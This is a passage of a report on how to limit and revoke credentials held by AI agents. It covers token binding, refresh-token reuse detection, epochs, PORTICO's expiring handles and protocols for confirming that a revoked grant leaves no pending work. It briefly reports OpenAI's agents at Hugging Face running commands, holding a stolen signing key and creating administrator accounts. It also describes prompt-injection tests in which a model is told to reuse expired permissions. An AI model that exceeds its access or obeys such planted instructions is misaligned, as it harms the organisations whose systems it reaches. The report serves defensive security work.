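Mutual TLS does the same with certificates. In an ordinary encrypted connection, only the server presents a certificate, but with mutual TLS the client presents one too, and the issuer ties the token to the client's certificate. The service then accepts the token only over a connection whose client holds that certificate's private key. Client certificates are awkward for people using browsers, which is one reason DPoP exists. Mutual TLS is easier to use between two professionally managed servers. South notes that FAPI, a security profile for high-risk services such as bank transfers,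 requires either mutual TLS or DPoP.

Either method would stop a thief who has only the token, for example from a log or a support case. The file of 285 Gainsight tokens would have been useless without the matching keys. At Drift, the thieves could have signed the proofs themselves if the keys had been in the environment variables they copied. If a separate device or service had made the signatures without releasing the key, the copied tokens would not have worked on the thieves' own servers.

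Protecting a key from copying does not stop a thief who can use it where it is stored. InfoQ's *The DPoP Storage Paradox* describes this problem in web browsers, which can store a private key so that no program can read it. Malicious code in the page can still make the browser sign with the key, and the service receives a valid proof. According to *DPoP Attacker Model*, the only defence against such code is probably to keep it out of the page.

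The same document lists proofs prepared in advance as a threat. If a service checks only the date in the proof, an attacker with brief access to the agent could have it sign proofs with future dates and steal them along with the token. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent value that the service chose.

Key binding would have done little against OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face once they could run commands on its servers. But unless they had a copy of the key, they would have had to work through those servers, and disconnecting the servers would have ended that access. A copied bearer token keeps working after the servers are disconnected.

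An agent can also misuse its own key if someone plants hostile instructions in a web page or document that it reads, an attack called prompt injection. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes keeping keys out of the text that the language model reads, in a separate program called a wallet. The agent can ask the wallet to sign but never receives the key, so a hostile instruction cannot make the agent reveal it. The paper also suggests that the wallet send its proofs straight to the service and report to the agent only whether they succeeded.

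Keeping the key in the wallet prevents its theft, but a deceived agent can still ask for a signature it should not have. The wallet therefore needs rules about what it signs, such as a spending limit or a user's approval for each request. Subramanian and Sengupta's paper is a proposal and does not test how often such rules would stop an attack.

### How reuse reveals a thief

Single-use refresh tokens can expose a thief who uses one to renew access, because either the thief or the real agent eventually presents a token that has already been used. *NEBULA* (Teodori, 2026), a specification for such tokens, groups all the refresh tokens descended from one login into a family.

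In the table below, a thief copies the agent's current refresh token, R1, at 09:00:

| | Agent renews first | Thief renews first |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | The agent exchanges R1 for R2 | The thief exchanges R1 for R2 |
| 09:20 | The thief presents R1 | The agent presents R1 |
| What the issuer knows | Someone has used R1 twice | Someone has used R1 twice |
| If it only refuses R1 | The agent keeps R2 | The thief keeps R2 |
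| If it revokes the family | Both lose access | Both lose access |

In both cases, revoking the whole family stops the thief from getting new access tokens, but the user has to log in again. Any access token the thief already has may keep working until it expires.

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) requires the issuer to revoke only the active refresh token. This has the same result as revoking the whole family, as long as the family has only one active token. Teodori describes how it can end up with two. Two requests present the same refresh token, R1, at the same instant. The issuer finds R1 unused both times and gives each caller a different new token. Each caller then renews with its own tokens and never presents an old one again, so the issuer never detects the theft.

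A program that retries too quickly can cause this by accident, and Teodori reproduced it with an early draft of his design. To fix it, he has the database check that R1 is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step, so only one of the two requests can succeed. The issuer cancels the token it prepared for the other request and tells that caller to try again.

Detection also fails if the issuer deletes its records too early. Suppose a nightly cleanup job removes used tokens to save space. If someone presents R1 the next day, the issuer finds no record of it and refuses the request without revoking the family, so a thief with R2 keeps access. NEBULA therefore requires the issuer to keep records of used tokens until the family's final expiry date.

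Detection also fails if the real agent never renews its token again. Many issuers end a session after a period without activity, but the thief's renewals count as activity and restart that period. Teodori points out that the only reliable limit in this case is a final expiry date that the issuer sets at login and never extends. This limit matters for forgotten agents, as the Vercel case shows. After Context.ai shut down its product, no working application was left to present an old token and reveal the thief.

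Unreliable networks cause false alarms. If the issuer's reply gets lost, the agent still has only the old token, R1, and looks like a thief when it presents R1 again. NEBULA lets an issuer allow these retries for a short time, but turns this off by default. When retries are allowed, a thief who presents R1 within that time, before the agent has used the replacement token, R2, receives a working token, and the issuer cancels R2. The agent's next renewal then fails without triggering a theft alert. Teodori recommends watching for an unusual number of these failures wherever retries are allowed.

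NEBULA has implementations in ten programming languages, and all must pass the same 38 tests, which check that they behave alike in the situations tested. Teodori reports no independent security audit and no use in production, so the design's main value so far is its list of mistakes to avoid.

### When outsiders can end a session

One of those mistakes is in the revocation interface. Each NEBULA token has a public part, which the issuer uses to look up its record, and a secret part, which proves that the caller holds the token. The public part may appear in logs, and anyone who copies the database can read it.

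An earlier version of the design accepted a token's public part alone as a request to revoke. Anyone who could read a log line could log that user out, and anyone with a copy of the database could log out everybody. NEBULA now also requires the secret part, and it checks the secret before it looks for reuse. Otherwise, an outsider could combine the public part of an old token with a made-up secret, and the issuer would revoke the whole family as if it had detected a theft.

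For defenders who have only the log line and not the token, NEBULA has separate operations that revoke a family or all of a user's sessions. The application has to check that whoever requests them is authorised. A company that exposes these operations without this check recreates the original problem on a larger scale.

### Whether short lifetimes are enough

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Delinea argued that short-lived credentials would have made most of Hugging Face's credential rotation unnecessary. Others want prompt revocation even when credentials are short-lived. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for tool gateways, requires that revoking a key take effect immediately everywhere the gateway accepts it. It also calls for rate limits and short periods in which an agent may make changes without approval. The revocation requirement is easier to meet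 than it sounds because the specification assumes that every request passes through a single gateway.

Subramanian and Sengupta consider two approaches. An issuer could make all tokens last about five minutes and refuse to renew them after a revocation, or services could check each token's validity online. They find the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases because it lets tokens be revoked at short notice. In their example, several agents plan a holiday with a budget of $5,000, and the user can stop them by revoking the main agent's token. With five-minute tokens alone, the agents could keep spending for up to five minutes after the revocation.

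How much prompt revocation adds after a theft depends on how soon someone notices it. Suppose a thief with a refresh token makes 50 calls a second, and compare an access token that works for five minutes after the decision to revoke with a check that ends access in five seconds:

| Time until the decision to revoke | Calls with five-minute expiry | Calls with a five-second cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15,500 | 750 |
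| 6 hours | 1,095,000 | 1,080,250 |

Prompt revocation prevents about 95% of the calls when an automatic alarm triggers the decision within seconds. It prevents little more than 1% when the decision comes after six hours, which is closer to the delays in the earlier cases. A company should still prepare to revoke tokens promptly, because it does not know in advance how quickly it will notice a theft, and because some calls are so harmful that even 750 are too many.

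### What MCP requires

The July 2026 version of MCP adopts some of these limits. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and has agents send a bearer token with every request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds rules about theft:

| Limit | Rule in MCP |
|---|---|
| Time | Issuers should keep access tokens short-lived, but there is no maximum |
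| Number of uses | No rule |
| Holder | No requirement to bind tokens to a key |
| Renewal | Issuers must replace refresh tokens at each use for applications that cannot keep a secret |
| Destination | A server must accept only tokens issued for it, and must not pass them on to other services |

The destination rule limits where a thief can use a stolen token, but not how often or for how long. These rules also do not specify how quickly a server must refuse a revoked token, although implementers must also follow the security practices of OAuth 2.1.

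The renewal rule doesn't cover many hosted agents, for which the issuer relies on the client secret instead. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the issuer decides whether to provide a refresh token at all. MCP's guidance warns that a malicious application could register itself and request one.

In March 2026, a proposal to add key binding through DPoP was under review but was not among the maintainers' priorities. By August, Model Context Protocol (2026) had included finishing the proposal and encouraging its adoption in a priority area, aiming to replace pasted API keys and long-lived tokens. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, also outlines how agents should identify themselves, but South finds that it leaves many of the harder questions open.

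MCP servers that run on the user's own computer mostly fall outside these rules. They communicate with the agent through a local channel, and under the specification, they should take their credentials from the environment. The credential is often a static API key stored in an environment variable, with no expiry date, no limit on uses and no restriction on who can use it.

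## Two designs for invalidating a whole capability set

Limits on a token's lifetime, uses or holder apply to one token at a time, but an agent may hold dozens of permissions and may have passed some of them on. Operating system designers had a similar problem in the 1970s. Programs could copy capabilities and give them to other programs, so the owner of a file could not easily find every copy. *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems* (Redell, 1974) examined this conflict between distributing access freely and revoking it later. One solution is to make every copy point to an intermediate record, which points to the file. When the owner deletes the record, all the copies stop working, including those the owner never knew about. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described similar forms of indirection.

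### One number for many permissions

An epoch works much the same way, except that the intermediate record holds a number. Suppose the sales agent has 30 permissions across four services, each permission marked "sales agent, epoch 7". It has also given a lookup sub-agent ten narrower permissions with the same mark. A service accepts a request only if the permission's epoch number matches the agent's current epoch. Defenders can therefore invalidate all 40 permissions by raising the epoch to 8, without having to list them first. They then issue new permissions marked 8, through a login that the thief could not have copied.

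A list of revoked tokens would work less well than epochs because it grows with every revocation and can include only the tokens that defenders know about. With epochs, a service stores one number per agent.

Someone has to decide what each epoch number covers. If a company with 50 agents uses a single epoch for all of them, revoking access after one theft also stops the 49 agents that had nothing to do with it. If it uses a separate epoch for each task, defenders can stop one task without disturbing the others, but they take longer to decide what to revoke because they have to work out which tasks the thief could reach.

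The epoch number must also never go down. If an administrator restores the issuer's database from a backup made before the theft, the current epoch goes back to 7 and the thief's permissions work again.

Changing the epoch has no effect on credentials that don't carry one, such as the static API key in the agent's configuration or a user account that a thief created in the customer database. The new number also has to reach the services, with the delays described earlier for revocation messages.

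### A permission that ends with its subtask

Defenders usually raise an epoch after something has gone wrong. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses epochs routinely to remove a coding agent's permissions as soon as it has finished with them. The system, PORTICO, is a program that sits between the agent's language model and its tools. Each task has a contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may ask for later, what it may never use, and which events end a temporary permission.

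In his main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to a program. The setting starts in the file that handles requests and has to reach the file that converts data for storage or transmission.

| Stage | What the agent does | What PORTICO does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Begins work on the first file | Offers that file, its test and the command that runs the test |
| Stray attempt | Tries to read some packaging notes | Refuses, because the contract forbids it |
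| Request | Asks for access to the second file | Finds a rule in the contract that allows it |
| Grant | Waits for its next turn | Creates one handle for reading the file and one for writing to it |
| Use | Reads and edits the file through the handles | Checks each handle and allows the action |
| Closure | Runs the tests, which pass | Cancels both handles and stops offering them |
| Reuse | Presents an old handle | Refuses before anything changes |

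A handle is a reference that means nothing outside PORTICO. The server records each handle's task, epoch, file and type of action, so the agent can't write with a read handle or use one file's handle to open another. When the grant closes, its epoch closes too, and all its handles stop working at once. If the agent needs the file again, PORTICO has to make a new grant with new handles, and the old ones stay invalid.

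The model may still remember the file's name after closure. This doesn't matter, because PORTICO accepts a name only in a request for access.

The agent cannot open or extend a grant by explaining why it needs one. PORTICO closes grants on events it can observe or authenticate, such as the result of a test it ran itself, a change of phase in the workflow or a decision by a person. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO logs the statement as untrusted text. If PORTICO trusted such statements, a malicious instruction hidden in a file could make the model write whatever would keep its access open.

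### What ten rejected reuses show

To test the effect of closure alone, Santos-Grueiro built a second system that started with the same permissions and made the same grants at the same turns, but never withdrew them. Both systems completed all ten runs without going outside the contract. The agent then tried to read a file again after the subtask that needed it had ended.

| | PORTICO | Same grants, never withdrawn |
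|---|---|---|
| Runs completed within the contract | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later reuses rejected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Later reuses allowed | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The results split completely between the two systems, but this follows almost directly from the design, since the systems differ only in whether they withdraw permissions. Santos-Grueiro also treats repeated runs of the same task as checks on reproducibility, not as independent samples. The ten runs show that closure works in these tasks, but not how often a real agent would misuse an old permission.

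Six further cases come closer to an attack. In each, the language model Qwen3-Coder 30B used a temporary permission once for its proper purpose. After closure, the model received a planted instruction to use the permission again to change a file, alter the version-control data or send something over the network. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the system without closure carried out all six. There were only two cases of each kind, so this too is a demonstration rather than an estimate of risk.

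A third system checked handles in the same way as PORTICO before carrying anything out, but kept showing the model a broad menu of possible actions. It also blocked all six attempts, so the check stops the misuse, and hiding expired options from the model adds little security when the check is sound. Hiding them might reduce wasted effort, but the results conflict. Over one set of 20 runs, PORTICO had to block 67 forbidden attempts, compared with 84 for the system with the broad menu. In another set of tasks, PORTICO blocked 48 and the other system 39.

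Closure leaves more work unfinished. In the main set of repair tasks, agents under PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. In extra tests on real software projects, they succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while agents that kept their permissions for the whole task succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or gave the agent no way to request it again, and some models did not make the request. Better contracts could fix part of this, but Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long it takes to write one.

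PORTICO can only stop actions that pass through it, so the agent must have no other route to its tools. It also needs a catalogue that correctly states what each call will touch. This is hard to state for command-line tools, where one instruction can read a file, change another and contact a server, so PORTICO refuses commands it cannot classify unless a person approves them. If the contract mistakenly allows access to a file, PORTICO will allow it too.

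The main benefit against a thief is a smaller capability set. Someone who takes control of the agent at noon gets only the permissions open at noon, not everything the agent has used since morning. But a thief who copies a password or token that the tools use to log in to a service can access that service directly, bypassing PORTICO.

If a grant closes after PORTICO has allowed an action but before the action takes effect, the action may still go through. The test system avoided this by handling one request at a time. Santos-Grueiro requires any system that handles several requests at once either to put closures and actions in a strict order or to check the handle again immediately before the action takes effect. This is feasible when one program controls all the tools, but much harder when the agent has left work with other companies' services.

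### A message and a reservation that survive revocation

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, ask when a company can be sure that nothing depending on a revoked grant can still act. They call this state quiescence. It is "root-scoped" because it concerns one root, or original source of permission, such as the sales manager's grant to her agent. Work that depends on other people's grants can continue.

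In their central example, an agent leaves two things behind. One is a message in a queue, which stores instructions until another program collects them. The other is a reservation at an outside service. The details here are hypothetical. The sales agent reserves $20,000 of advertising space and queues a message telling a remote worker, a program on another company's servers, to confirm the purchase that evening. In the afternoon, the security team finds that someone has stolen the agent's credentials and planted this order. The team shuts the agent down and gets three encouraging results:

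| What the team sees | What it establishes | Why the purchase can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The task system acknowledges the cancellation | The system received the request or tried to act on it | The worker can still collect the message |
| The issuer revokes the agent's token | The issuer no longer accepts the token | The queue accepted the message earlier and does not check the token again |
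| The agent's process exits | The agent no longer runs on that machine | The message and the reservation are on other machines |

That evening, the worker collects the message and confirms the purchase. This happens without any malfunction, because both MCP and A2A treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. They do so because a remote service may already be past the point where it can stop.

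This kind of leftover work requires nothing more from the thief. With a stolen token that a service does not yet refuse, as in the 16-host experiment, the thief would have to make a new call after the revocation.

### From a new epoch to a verdict

Zhu and Wang's protocol takes the company from a decision to revoke to a signed statement about what remains:

1. A central ledger raises the epoch of the sales manager's grant. In the same step, it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages that programs have already sent under the old epoch.
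2. The issuer stops creating, passing on or widening permissions under the old epoch.
3. Each service installs a fence, a rule that refuses any action under the old epoch from that moment on.
4. The services account for every message on the list and for every action they accepted before their fences went up.
5. A separate program checks their signed reports and returns one of three verdicts.

The first two steps stop the problem from growing, but they don't stop work that already has permission. Suppose the ledger raises the epoch at 09:00:00 and the advertising service installs its fence four seconds later. If a purchase reaches the service at 09:00:02, the service accepts it. That purchase stands, and the service must issue a receipt identifying it. A purchase that arrives at 09:00:05 fails.

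The service decides this from the order of entries in its own log, without comparing its clock with the ledger's, so a slow clock cannot make a late purchase look early. Investigators can also use the receipts to list exactly what the thief did between the revocation and the fence.

Messages in transit need separate treatment because the sender has finished with them and the recipient has not yet received them, so every service can correctly report that it has nothing left to do. Computer scientists faced the same problem decades ago when they tried to determine whether a computation spread over several machines had ended.

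Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique identifier and require exactly one recorded outcome for each: a known recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that the service enforces. If a recipient accepted the message, the resulting work goes on the list too. Comparing only totals could miss errors, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

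Suppose the ledger lists 12 messages, and the reports show that recipients accepted seven and fences refused four. The verdict depends on what the company knows about the twelfth:

| What the reports show | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The twelfth message expired, and the seven accepted jobs have ended or no longer depend on the old grant | Quiescent |
| The records are complete, and the twelfth message is still waiting | Not quiescent |
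| One service has not reported, so the message may or may not have arrived | Indeterminate |

A known problem takes priority over missing information. If one service has a live job and another has not answered, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the missing answer could not improve it. An indeterminate verdict changes only when new evidence arrives, whereas many systems treat a request as finished after a time limit.

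"Quiescent" means only that the old grant can cause no new effects at the listed services. Some programs may still be running, the agent's task may be unfinished, and reaching this state does not undo a purchase that a service accepted before its fence. A service left off the list could still act, just as an unlisted gateway could in the 16-host experiment.

### Seventeen cases on a local ledger

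Zhu and Wang wrote a working version of the ledger and ran 17 cases, all of which ended as they had specified beforehand. The most useful cases separate the effects of cancelling, raising the epoch and installing a fence. In each of these, a worker had already scheduled an action when the shutdown began. It acknowledged the cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway.

| What the shutdown included | Cases | The late action |
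|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted |
| Cancellation and a new epoch | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, a new epoch and a fence | 2 | Refused |

The middle row matters most for a company that plans to rely on epochs. After the epoch number was raised, work already scheduled continued to run until the service receiving the action began to enforce the new number.

In two more cases, the fence held after a restart and against a second process that had loaded the old data before the revocation. When other cases left out a fence, a service's report or the ending of a message, the program correctly withheld the "quiescent" verdict.

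Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate checker that shares no code with the ledger, and it agreed with all 17 results. They then altered records from the tests in 44 ways, for example by changing a record so that a message was sent after the revocation, and recomputed the digital fingerprints so that the altered records looked intact. The checker rejected all 44. This is a better test than corrupting a file, because the checker had to detect that the events no longer made sense.

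All of this ran locally, with no requests over a network. The worker was a real separate process, but the "services" were labels in a file and the effects were harmless records. The tests can therefore show that the program follows its own rules in the cases chosen for testing, but not whether a real mail provider or database would install a fence correctly, or how long a company would wait for a verdict.

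The general claim that the protocol never wrongly declares a grant quiescent comes instead from a mathematical proof. The proof assumes that the list of services is complete, that every effect passes through a fence, and that nobody has compromised the services or the keys that sign their reports. The last assumption might fail in a case like that of OpenAI's agents, which held a signing key stolen from Hugging Face.

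### When cutting everything is too much

The remote worker in Zhu and Wang's example has permission from a second root. Suppose it also buys ads for the company's marketing director, under her own grant. If defenders shut down everything that the sales agent gave work to, they stop the worker and the director's advertising campaign. This is over-revocation, which removes permissions that did not depend on the revoked one.

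Many designers accept this drawback. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) credits Deochake's heartbeat credentials with already supporting revocation throughout a hierarchy of agents. MacGuire (2026), in *xChk*, describes an identity provider that revokes every descendant in a delegation chain. Revoking every descendant suits a strict hierarchy, in which each agent gets its permission from exactly one parent, but goes wrong when agents share a worker.

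Database researchers had to make the same choice long before AI agents. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified ways of revoking a permission that someone has passed on. As Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain, the classification asks three questions with two answers each, which gives eight schemes:

| Question | First answer | Second answer |
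|---|---|---|
| Who loses access? (propagation) | Local: only the direct recipient | Global: also everyone to whom the recipient passed it |
| What about permission from others? (dominance) | Weak: the recipient keeps it | Strong: the recipient loses it too, if those others depend on the revoker |
| Can someone grant it again? (resilience) | Delete: yes, at once | Negative: no, a ban overrides new grants until someone lifts it |

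The right scheme depends on the reason for revoking. When an employee moves to another department, Cramer and Casini suggest leaving in place the permissions she gave to colleagues, which makes the revocation local. When someone has abused their rights, it makes more sense to also remove the permissions they passed on.

After a credential theft, a global revocation is the natural choice because the thief may have passed permissions to programs of their own. A ban is safer than a deletion, since a thief with a second credential could grant the deleted permission again. A weak revocation is enough if the thief only sent the worker instructions, and it lets the worker keep the marketing director's permission. If the thief may have taken over the worker, her permission is exposed too, and the defenders should use a strong revocation to remove both.

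Cramer and Casini also find faults in the original definitions. In one of their examples, an administrator who can make strong revocations deletes a user's permission and later turns out to be untrustworthy. Taking away the administrator's rights does not restore the deleted permission. A thief with an administrator's credential could do the same to permissions across an entire company. Cramer and Casini therefore define strong revocations as bans that lose their effect if the person who imposed them loses the right to impose them.

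### Keeping permission that has another source

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn the weak, global choice into an exact rule for AI agents. They draw each act of delegation as an arrow from the agent that gives permission to the one that receives it. An agent is authorised if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted root. When someone revokes the arrow *e* in the network *G*, the agents that should lose access are:

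*T* = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that a path can reach. In words, an agent loses access only if every path to it used the revoked arrow.

Suppose the company authorises agents A and B, both delegate to a shared worker C, and C delegates to D. If A withdraws its permission from C, the path through B remains, so *T* is empty and nobody loses access. Cutting off everything downstream of the revoked delegation would instead stop both C and D.

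The opposite error is under-revocation, which leaves a thief with access rather than interrupting legitimate work. If A is C's only source of permission, both C and D should lose access. But if D belongs to another company, a system that searches only A's company will find C and miss D.

The VERA researchers compared the rules by running 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several sources of permission. The researchers then withdrew single delegations from the recorded runs. In 320 cases, the affected agent still had permission from someone else. VERA's rule always kept that agent working, while cutting off everything downstream always stopped it. A search limited to one company missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another company.

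As with PORTICO, these perfect scores follow from the definitions. The researchers also chose the workflows, and the 320 cases include many repeats. About half the combinations had a shared agent, which is more useful for a company to know because it suggests that over-revocation would not be rare in systems built this way.

Defenders also have to calculate the effects of simultaneous revocations together. In the example, C keeps its access if defenders revoke only A's delegation or only B's. After both revocations, C has no source of permission, but a program that calculates each result separately and combines them will wrongly show that C keeps its access. In randomly generated networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. An incident team that revokes dozens of grants in one afternoon is particularly likely to encounter this error.

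VERA's rule protects any agent with a second valid source of permission. This is a weakness after a theft, because a thief who still controls another account can provide that second source. If the thief used both A's and B's credentials to authorise their own worker, revoking A's delegation leaves that worker running. The rule doesn't distinguish genuine grants from the thief's, so the defenders have to do that first.

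### What a worker has to do to continue

Keeping the shared worker creates a problem that VERA doesn't address. The worker may have valid permission from the marketing director and still hold a job that the thief gave it under the sales manager's grant. If the company leaves the worker alone because of the director's permission, the thief's job may go ahead under that permission.

Zhu and Wang solve this by recording which permission each job uses. A job under the revoked grant can continue only if the worker also has current permission for that job from someone else, and only after the job switches to that permission. The system checks the other permission afresh, then makes the switch in one indivisible step, and the job may not change or grow as it switches. In the advertising example, the marketing director's own campaign continues untouched. The $20,000 order can switch only if her grant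 covers that specific purchase. Otherwise, the fence blocks it.

Some jobs need approval from two people. If a purchase requires both the sales manager's and the marketing director's permission, revoking either one stops it. VERA's rule does not cover such jobs because it treats any one path as enough. Zhu and Wang's rule does cover them, and in one of their 17 cases the program refused a job that needed two permissions but came with only one.

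Both approaches require a record of who granted each permission, not just a list of current permissions. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why with the example of a scheduled data export. In one system, the agent that scheduled the export got its permission only from a managing agent. In the other, it also has a grant directly from the organisation. The current permissions are the same in both systems, but when the organisation revokes the managing agent's grant, the first system has to stop the export and the second should let it run.

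The extra record is small. By the formulas of Choi and colleagues, a system with 100 agents and one type of permission needs about 100 bits of memory if nobody revokes a permission, and up to about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) if somebody does. The difficulty is collecting the information, especially from other companies.

A company also should not rely on a language model's memory for the decision. Choi and colleagues gave four models short extracts of the history for 16 pairs of cases that looked alike but needed opposite answers. Each model got at most two pairs right. When the models were also given the decision from a trusted record, each got 15 or 16 pairs right. A conventional program with the full record can make the decision and refuse the action, whatever the model concludes.

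### Services that cannot be certified

PORTICO and root-scoped quiescence both fail when an outside service can neither refuse old permissions nor report what it has done with them. Zhu and Wang prove this with the same kind of argument as the paper on the 16-host experiment. Such a service looks the same whether it has finished all work from the revoked grant or still has a delayed job to run, so the only safe verdict is "indeterminate".

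PORTICO has the same limit in a simpler form. If a tool can act without going through PORTICO, closing a grant does not constrain what that tool does next.

Several things from the earlier cases would fall into this category. A fence could not stop a webhook, because it presents no permission to check. An administrator account like those the agents created at OpenAI would appear in the accounting only if the server had recorded which permission its creator used. The service that issued an ordinary API key would have to revoke it separately and then report whether any accepted work remained.

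A company can cover some of these services by putting its own gateway in front of them to act as the fence. This works only if the agent and its sub-agents have no other route to the service and the credential for it never leaves the gateway. The gateway cannot stop work that the service has already accepted. For that, the company needs a way to list and cancel outstanding jobs, or a deadline after which the service reliably drops them.

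If the service offers neither, the verdict may stay indeterminate permanently. The company can still limit the damage, for example by closing its account or asking the provider to manually search for pending jobs. In the advertising example, someone would have to call the seller and cancel the reservation before the evening.
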